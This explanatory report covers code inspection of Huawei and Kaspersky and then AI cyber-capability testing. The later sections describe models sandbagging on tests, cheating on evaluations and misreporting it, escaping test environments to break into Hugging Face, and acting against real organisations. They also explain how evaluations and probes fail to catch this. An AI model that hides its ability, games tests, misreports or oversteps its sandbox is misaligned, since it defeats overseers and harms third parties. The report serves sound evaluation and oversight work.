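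When the inspectors found a flaw, they told Huawei, the affected telephone companies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes one exception, in 2019, when they found a flaw serious enough to matter nationally and withheld the full details from Huawei while British networks protected themselves. Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, so GCHQ was also learning about weaknesses in other countries' networks. Governments that refuse to be inspected fear that a foreign intelligence agency will learn about their weaknesses in this way.

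### What the inspectors found

| Year | Product evaluations | Flaws and other issues reported | Builds matched to source code | The board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | "A significant number" | One product | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | Checks on three more unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more than in 2018 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
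| 2020 | 24 | No total given | Eight builds | No overall improvement in quality |

Many of the flaws were serious, and many were elementary, such as default passwords. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, the inspectors found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw. The copies came from four different versions of the library. A later release had only six full copies but still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

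The NCSC attributed the rise in 2019 to the centre's growing skill and to some especially badly written components, not to a further decline in quality. If so, the earlier inspections had probably missed many flaws. The inspectors worked full time, held security clearances and had the owner's cooperation, and they were looking for ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. They were presumably less likely to find a flaw that somebody had carefully hidden.

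The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board offered only limited assurance. One reason was that many products relied on an old operating system that its maker would soon stop supporting. Another was that the inspectors could not tell whether they were reading the right code.

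### Why reading the source code is not enough

An inspector can learn about the equipment from source code only if the equipment's binary, the compiled file it runs, came from that code. After the SolarWinds intrusion, investigators found that the attackers had put a program on the company's build server that swapped in an altered source file during compilation and then restored the original. Anyone who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, but customers were installing a binary with a backdoor.

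To rule this out, inspectors have to establish several things in order:

1. The company has handed over all the source code for the product.
2. The inspectors have the same compiler, settings and other build tools as the company.
3. When they compile the code themselves, they get the binary that the company released.
4. The network's equipment is running that binary and not some other version.
5. All of this is still true after each update.

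Huawei failed at the first step for years. The centre first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011 and could not, because a team at headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British companies had bought. The team may have done this for convenience and not to deceive. When Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, every new package was larger than the one it replaced. The reassuring verdict of 2016 was therefore based on incomplete files.

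The third step is much easier with a reproducible build. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same binary, down to the last bit. The inspector then only has to compare two hashes. Most software is not reproducible unless its developers make an effort, because compilers often record the build time or folder name and may process files in a different order each time. One differing bit changes the whole hash, so the inspector cannot tell a harmless timestamp from a hidden extra instruction without examining every difference.

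Huawei and the centre aimed for a weaker standard called binary equivalence, under which the two binaries may differ as long as somebody can explain the differences. Even this was hard, because some of Huawei's compilers gave different results from the same code, and the virtual machines it used to build its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. The first success was a broadband product, but no British company could install that version because it did not fit the rest of their networks. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, and the board gave the same figure for 2020. Huawei promised to extend binary equivalence to all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

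The NCSC wanted every Huawei build to be routinely repeatable, but the eight successes came from a special project for one customer. Updates made the work harder. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station because the patches for different British networks were so large. Huawei said the versions all came from a single global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

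A perfect match would still leave the compiler itself. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a way in whenever it compiles the login program. It also adds this trick to any new version of the compiler, so the trick survives even though nobody can find it in the compiler's source code. An inspector who used that compiler would reproduce the company's binary exactly, with the way in included. Building the compiler with a second, unrelated one can expose the trick, but this takes further work. (Anyone who tests an AI model faces a similar problem in showing that it is the model in use.)

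### Mistake or sabotage

Once inspectors have the right code, they still have to judge whether its flaws are accidental or deliberate. A program that copies data without checking its length may let an attacker overwrite memory and take control. The code is the same whether a programmer forgot the check or a spy left it out on purpose, and the same exploit works against it.

An attempt to sabotage Linux in 2003 shows how small a deliberate flaw can be. Somebody slipped two lines into a copy of its source code that looked like a routine check on whether the user was the system's administrator. The lines had one equals sign where the check needed two. In the programming language C, two equals signs compare values and one sets a value, so the code would have made the user an administrator. The developers became suspicious of the change because their main archive had no record of its approval.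 Huawei's poor records would have made this kind of detection difficult.

Some of Huawei's code looked suspicious. Its programmers were supposed to use "safe" copying functions that check lengths, but in some files the inspectors found an instruction that made the compiler replace a function with "SAFE" in its name with the ordinary unsafe one. Someone reading the rest of the code would have seen safe functions, while the compiled program used unsafe ones. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. In 2019 Huawei repaired a set of critical flaws and, in the same patch, added a command that switched off other protections.

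The NCSC nevertheless did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Darroch's review had also found that the flaws known by 2013 could be explained as genuine errors. Error seems the most likely explanation, since a saboteur would hardly need hundreds of flaws or leave ten that were already public. But this reasoning applies to the flaws as a group and doesn't show that any particular one was accidental.

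A state can exploit accidental flaws as well as those it planted, so the origin of a flaw also matters less than it may seem. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them. A manufacturer that has done nothing wrong may therefore give the government flaws to exploit before customers have installed the patches.

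Huawei responded to the 2019 findings by pointing to a $2 billion programme to improve its software engineering, according to CRN's *British Watchdog Finds 'Serious' Huawei Security Vulnerabilities*. Before the five-year programme had ended, the British government ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which forced Huawei to redesign its products with different components. The NCSC feared it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products. The government has since replaced the oversight board with departmental arrangements, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

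### Why inspection did not save Kaspersky

The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky offered customers some of what Huawei had struggled to provide. It opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018 and later opened others on several continents. At these centres, government officials and business customers can read its source code, updates and virus detection rules, and can compile the code and compare the result with the version on sale. By 2024 Kaspersky was processing threat data from its North American users on servers in Switzerland.

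In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products anyway. Its Bureau of Industry and Security announced the ban in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* and described it as the first of its kind. New sales had to stop on 20 July, and updates for existing customers on 29 September.

The public reasons for banning Kaspersky's software, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), concern what the Russian government could make the company do later. They do not depend on finding anything malicious in the code. Russian law obliges companies to help the country's security service, the FSB, and Kaspersky did not dispute that this applied to it. Antivirus software can read every file on a computer, and updates change it constantly, so inspecting today's code cannot show what the company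 could later be made to do.

Some of the dangers would require no malicious code. Kaspersky could leave selected customers open to a particular virus by delaying their update. It could also tell Russian hackers which computers were running software with a known flaw. An inspector in Zurich could read every line of the antivirus program without detecting either action.

In 2014, by Kaspersky's own account, its software detected secret American hacking tools on a home computer and uploaded them for analysis, as it was designed to do with suspected malware. Kaspersky says its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered the files deleted. A different order from Moscow would have turned the same upload into espionage without any change to the program.

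Kaspersky replied that the department had relied on the political climate and theoretical concerns instead of a full evaluation of its products. It said its staff in Russia saw only data that could not be linked to individuals, it had safeguards against malicious code, and it had offered to let a trusted third party verify its products. The department answered that Kaspersky's leaders could change the company's internal policies at will and its engineers could design flaws into the code. The department's detailed response to Kaspersky's proposals is in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them came close to being enough.

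Kaspersky's defenders reasonably object that the department's reasoning would condemn almost any antivirus company in an unfriendly country, even an honest one. Other governments could apply the same reasoning to American companies, which also have to obey secret orders from their own intelligence agencies. But a third party could have verified only the code and procedures that existed at the time. The ban is best understood as a judgement about the Russian government's intentions and its power over the company, which better inspections would not have changed.

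### Companies that sell intrusion tools

Some companies openly sell offensive cyber capabilities. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that gives government customers access to a target's phone. Inspecting the code would confirm what the company already says about the program, and inspectors would have little trouble telling whether it was offensive or defensive. Governments that want to restrain such companies ask who the customers are and how those customers use the tools.

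Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies and campaigners to deal with the trade in commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. Its four principles are accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported. The code recommends that states regulate their own use of these tools and services, control exports, and consider a seller's conduct before buying.

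As of 2026, the code is voluntary, and the process has no inspectors and no power to punish. Israel was not among the governments that first supported the code. Many of the first supporters are potential customers, so they have influence over sellers but also a reason not to look too closely at their own purchases.

Evidence of use can be stronger than evidence of possession, because victims can collect it without the seller's permission. WhatsApp detected attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019 and sued NSO, and in December 2024 a US judge found NSO liable. A regulator that wanted to catch abuse before the victims did would need the customers' records of whom they had targeted. NSO has long said that it does not routinely see these records, so even a full inspection of the company might not find them.

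## Testing what an AI system can do

Testers have to assess an AI model's skills by giving it tasks, because nobody can yet identify those skills by reading its parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces. An inspector could, by contrast, read the code of the Pegasus spyware and see what it does. Testers cannot safely let a model attack a real bank, so they use proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for a real attack. Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models.

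As test tasks become more realistic, success becomes stronger evidence that a model could carry out a real attack, but failure becomes weaker evidence that it could not, because a realistic task offers more ways to fail. A model that cannot solve a beginner's exercise is very unlikely to break into a company, while a model that fails against a well-defended company may still get into a poorly defended one.

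### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The model must find a hidden string of characters, called the flag, for example by breaking into a small website or working out what a compiled program does. A computer can check the answer, and the tester knows that a solution exists.

Scores on these puzzles have risen fast. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's hardest set of puzzles by April 2026, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one puzzle in that set that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours.

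AISI also measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can finish with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months means a nearly sixfold increase in a year. If a developer's model failed a hacking test last year, that result is therefore a poor guide to what its current model can do.

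Both of those models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite of puzzles, so they are at the limit of what the suite can measure. Puzzles that are too easy for the best models are still useful for ruling out a capability in weaker ones. If a model gets plenty of help and still fails exercises meant for people with less than a year's experience, it probably cannot do an expert's work. But each puzzle covers only a few skills, and a model that is very bad at cryptography may be good at attacking websites.

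Testers can also give the model a description of a publicly known flaw and ask it to write a working exploit. Failure is fairly strong evidence of absence, because a model that cannot exploit a described flaw is unlikely to find and exploit an unknown one in the same software. The evidence is weaker if the testers chose only difficult targets, because the model might still exploit easy, well-known flaws. Attackers can do a lot of damage with these because many owners are slow to install patches.

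### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must get through a series of computers and defences to reach a goal. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes one of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

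AISI's "Cooling Tower" range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the network. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In later tests, Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts.

When a model fails to complete a cyber range, AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or had the skill but could not follow a long plan. The difference matters for a claim that the model lacks offensive capabilities, because a human attacker could do the planning and leave the technical steps to the model.

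In December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, a well-protected company network with no deliberately built route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Sol's failures show that this network was too hard for it, at least as AISI ran the test. They offer little reassurance to companies with weaker networks, because Sol had earlier achieved the best result of any model on The Last Ones.

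### Real software

Some tests use real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The challenges are run by a testing laboratory that works closely with AI developers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, but neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite.

Human experts can also direct a model against hardened targets, as OpenAI did when Astra broke into a browser and an operating system. This is closer to what a capable state would do, but the result depends on the experts as well as the model.

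Failure on real software is hard to interpret because, unlike with a puzzle, the tester does not know whether a solution exists. The model may have missed a flaw, or there may have been no flaw within reach. Sol had failed at least 52 of the challenges that Astra solved. Until a better model solved them, nobody could have told from Sol's results whether those targets were secure.

### Helping a person

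A model that cannot carry out an attack alone might still help someone carry out one they otherwise could not. To measure this, researchers give people the same tasks with and without AI and compare the results. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people of varying skill attempted three multi-stage attacks, and that half of the participants had access to AI models.

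The AI made little statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

That falls well short of showing that the AI was no help. With about 78 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates can be as much as 16 percentage points either way, and it is wider within each skill group. The harder attacks were also too difficult for partial help to show up in the completion rate. Someone who gets from the second stage to the fifth with AI's help still counts as a failure if the attack has more stages.

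The result was also soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and work through a task by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real cybersecurity knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck. By the time RAND published the original trial in May, its finding about the harder attacks no longer described what a novice could do.

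### What 50 failures prove

Suppose a model tries to build a certain exploit 50 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 5.8%, it would have a 5% chance of failing all 50 attempts, and at any higher rate that chance would be smaller. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most 5.8%.

An attacker who makes 100 attempts at that rate has a 99.75% chance of succeeding at least once. Each batch of 50 attempts has a 5% chance of failing completely, so the chance that two batches both fail is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

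In general, if a model fails all *n* test attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. At that rate, the chance that an attacker with *m* attempts succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

| Test attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
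|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

A tester would need about 5,840 failures in a row before concluding that the attacker's chance of success is below 5%. This is feasible for a puzzle that takes a few minutes, but on a range like Zero Energy, at $168 a run, it would cost nearly $1 million for one model and one network. AISI gave models ten attempts at its earlier ranges. Ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of 26%. A model with a true success rate of 30%, which was Mythos Preview's score on Cooling Tower, would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

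These are worst cases, and the true rate may well be zero. An attacker may also be unable to make 100 attempts, because each attempt against a live network risks alerting its defenders. But someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can try repeatedly without alerting anyone.

The formula is valid only if each attempt is independent and the attacker uses the model as the tester did. If the model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may keep failing for the same reason, and the attacker gains little from repetition. If it fails because the tester gave it poor tools, even a thousand failures show very little about what an attacker with good tools could do.

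### Why a model may score below its ability

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools or further training. When elicitation is weak, test results reflect the testers' limitations as well as the model's.

Computing budget is the easiest limitation to measure. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of hacking puzzles only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million could have watched a model fail the range a thousand times and calculated a success rate below 0.3%, even if the model could complete it with more tokens.

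The time-horizon estimates also depend on the token budget. AISI based its 4.7-month doubling time on a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Raising the cap to 50 million increases the time horizon of the most capable models from roughly two hours to 14. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and a serious attacker would spend more than that.

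AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at different compute budgets instead of a single number. If the curve has flattened, more computing power probably won't help, and a low score is decent evidence of inability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was for Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges, it shows only the minimum the system can do.

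Tools and expertise also affect results, though their effect is harder to measure. AISI runs its puzzles with fairly simple software around the model, which keeps results comparable but understates what a better set-up could achieve. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has a reason to make this claim, but a state could spend far more than four weeks on such work.

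Refusals can also look like inability, and a tester without the developer's help cannot always tell the two apart. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do if someone got around them. AISI therefore asks developers to switch some safeguards off for its tests, as developers did for Zero Energy.

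### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability on a test. A model might do this strategically on its own, or because someone trained it to, such as a developer who wants to avoid the stricter safeguards that a high score would bring. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, et al., 2025) examines whether testers can detect it.

AISI ran the experiment as a game between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. The second team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To make this harder, the first team gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

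In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and were not allowed to train the models. They read transcripts, tried different instructions to see whether scores jumped, and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident in releasing was a sandbagger. The probes had given high readings for that model, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the testers did not rely on them.

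In the second phase, the testers had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. This exposed the sandbagger they had wanted to release and cleared one of the honest models. But they now wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which they had suspected in the first phase, so their total rose only to two out of five.

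That model hid its ability only on hacking puzzles. During the game, the testers trained it on other kinds of task, which had no effect, and ran out of time to train it on a solved hacking puzzle. When the researchers did so after the game, a single solved puzzle raised its score by about 35 percentage points. One correct example therefore restored full performance in both sandbaggers, as long as it came from a kind of test on which the model hid its ability.

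Two out of five is a poor score, since calling all five models honest would have scored three. But five models are too few to estimate how often testers would fail in general. Tossing a coin for each model would give an even lower score, one or zero, about 19% of the time.

The experiment has other limits. It used one team of testers, both sandbagging models in the main game came from the same original model, and the tests had clear right answers. The first team had also directly trained its models to underperform. A model that sandbagged to serve its own goals might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist further training better than these did. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with fine-tuning may not carry over to such a model.

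Fine-tuning is more useful for ruling out a capability than the testers' final score suggests. They lost points partly because training also improved some honest models, by ten percentage points in one case, so a jump in a model's score did not prove that it had been hiding anything. A tester who only wants to know what the model can do doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything, and can take the higher score as the better estimate. One precaution is to check that the example does not give away the answers. In a noughts-and-crosses test, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the example.

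Testers should also train the model on the ability they are worried about, because a model can behave normally on mathematics, general coding and science questions and still perform below its ability on hacking. This requires permission to fine-tune the model, time, and a correct solution to a similar task. No such solution exists for attacks that nobody has yet devised.

### Why a model may score above its ability

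High scores can also mislead. If a benchmark's answers are on the internet, they may have been in the model's training data, and the model may reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits for known flaws, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws that first became public between June and August 2026. Such a test has the same problem once its flaws appear in a later model's training data.

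Models also break the rules of tests. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models went outside the limits of its hacking tests. It counted an action as cheating if the rules prohibited it or it was out of scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive. All five models tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the scoring software to see whether it leaked the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

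When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably report that they had cheated, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half of the time. It was often missing from their written reasoning too. AISI used another AI model to look for cheating in the records of each run, and treats the resulting figures as minimums because that model may miss cases.

AISI also has people read the transcripts behind the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. This is another claim of absence, and its reliability depends on how likely the readers are to spot cheating. By contrast, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit research group that also tests models.

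A tester who discards every run in which a model cheated would lose some of the best evidence of what the model can do. If a model breaks into the computer that holds the answers, its score is invalid, but the break-in demonstrates the kind of ability the test was meant to detect. Downloading a published answer also invalidates the score, but it shows no hacking skill.

Even an honest success can overstate what a model would achieve against a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security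 Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

### When a test reaches real systems

Several tests in 2026 went beyond the simulation. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

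This was stronger evidence of capability than any success on a simulated network, because the target was a real company with its own defenders. Sol later failed every run of Zero Energy. Anyone who judged Sol by that result alone would probably have underestimated it, although the prototype may have done the harder part of the work at Hugging Face.

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which that search had missed, in August while gathering records for METR to review. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that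 its models might behave this way.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in its own testing in July, when a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits.

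Testing a dangerous capability is therefore risky, and the risk grows with the capability. The tests that give the best evidence run the strongest models without safeguards, with large budgets and against hard targets. AISI is now restricting internet access in its ranges, monitoring runs as they happen, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. Cutting a model off from the internet makes the test safer but also removes tools that an attacker would have, which makes a low score harder to interpret. Testers can supply the tools in advance if they can guess which ones the model will need.

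## Whether an AI system will stay incapable

A test measures one version of a model, with the tools and budget that the testers gave it. A developer who releases a model because it failed a hacking test is also predicting that it will keep failing, and that prediction can be wrong even if the test was sound.

Sometimes a model changes but keeps its name. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. Two equally able versions would differ by that much about a quarter of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. But only the later version completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range.

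More often the model stays the same while the things around it improve.

### Gains after the test

Better tools and more practice can improve an AI model's hacking a lot, at least on easy tasks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip to improve a coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. They tried giving the model more attempts, longer runs, better instructions and a better working procedure, and training it on its own successful solutions. Within that budget, and without help from a stronger model or a human expert, they could raise its score on puzzles from a high school hacking contest by more than 40% relative to its starting score. For example, a model that began at 50% would end above 70%.

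More computing time per task helps newer models most. When AISI raised the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model went from completing hacking tasks that take an expert about 40 minutes to completing ones that take about four hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that a fixed limit can increasingly understate what newer models can do.

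In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If the price of tokens falls to a quarter, an attacker can double the token budget twice for the same money, without changing the model. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit already cost only about $10 on average.

Evidence on combining models is more limited. OpenAI trained a weaker model on a stronger one's successful solutions to hacking puzzles, a form of distillation, which raised the weaker model's score by at most four percentage points. This was a small part of a larger fine-tuning experiment.

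### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the parameters. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a claim that the model is harmless later proves wrong.

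Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated the danger by the share of harmful requests the model refused. That describes only the model as released, which an attacker can change. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran a more demanding test, in which it trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at hacking and, separately, at tasks relevant to biological weapons (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

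The team assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero with little effect on its other abilities. For the hacking version, they also trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with access to security-testing tools and a web browser. They kept professional-level puzzles and five simulated networks for the final test.

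The extra training raised the model's score on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles, too many to make unnoticed on a live network.

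Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model did not try its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%.

OpenAI compared the result with its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. It had already judged o3 to be below that level. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in hacking or biology. OpenAI then published the original model.

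Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small and had no examples of real zero-days, that their tools were basic, and that they did not try adding large amounts of new text to the model's original training. They also say that running several models together might bring further gains, but they did not test this.

The simulated networks were too hard for o3 as well, so the zeros do not show whether attack training made gpt-oss any better at such attacks. The team compared gpt-oss's hacking only with that of o3, which attackers could not download, although it compared gpt-oss on biology with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The hacking results therefore give little information about how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. OpenAI also designed, ran and judged the test of its own product, though outside groups gave feedback.

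Wei and colleagues most likely got so much more from eight hours on one chip because they started with a less developed system and easier puzzles. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks, which left less for an attacker to gain. A developer therefore can't use either figure as a general allowance for future improvement and has to run the experiment on its own model.

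Even with these faults, the gpt-oss study supports a claim of inability much better than a refusal rate does. It gives a reasonable idea of what a well-funded attacker could have done with the model in August 2025, but much less of an idea of what an attacker could do with the tools and cheaper computing of 2027.

### Where open-weight models stand

Government institutes, mainly AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several stronger open-weight models in 2026. They often express a model's ability as a lag, the number of months between its release and that of a closed model with similar scores. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

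| Model and release | Average progress through The Last Ones | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 months on short hacking tasks (AISI); about 8 months in overall ability (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Step 11 of 32 | 4 to 7 months in hacking (AISI) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Step 17 of 32 | "Significantly below" the best closed models (AISI and CAISI) |
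| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Not reported | About 4 months (CAISI) |

The eight-month figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The figures for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 come from a joint assessment that CAISI (2026) published shortly before the model's parameters were due for release. K3 completed the full simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models reached step 28.5 on average. K3 also tried to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run its own code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

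GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, appeared a few weeks later and did better than K3 on the same set of flaws. The two models' results are not directly comparable, because Anthropic used a different set-up from CAISI. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is well within the range of chance.

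Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like GLM-5.3, but government testers reached broadly similar conclusions. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

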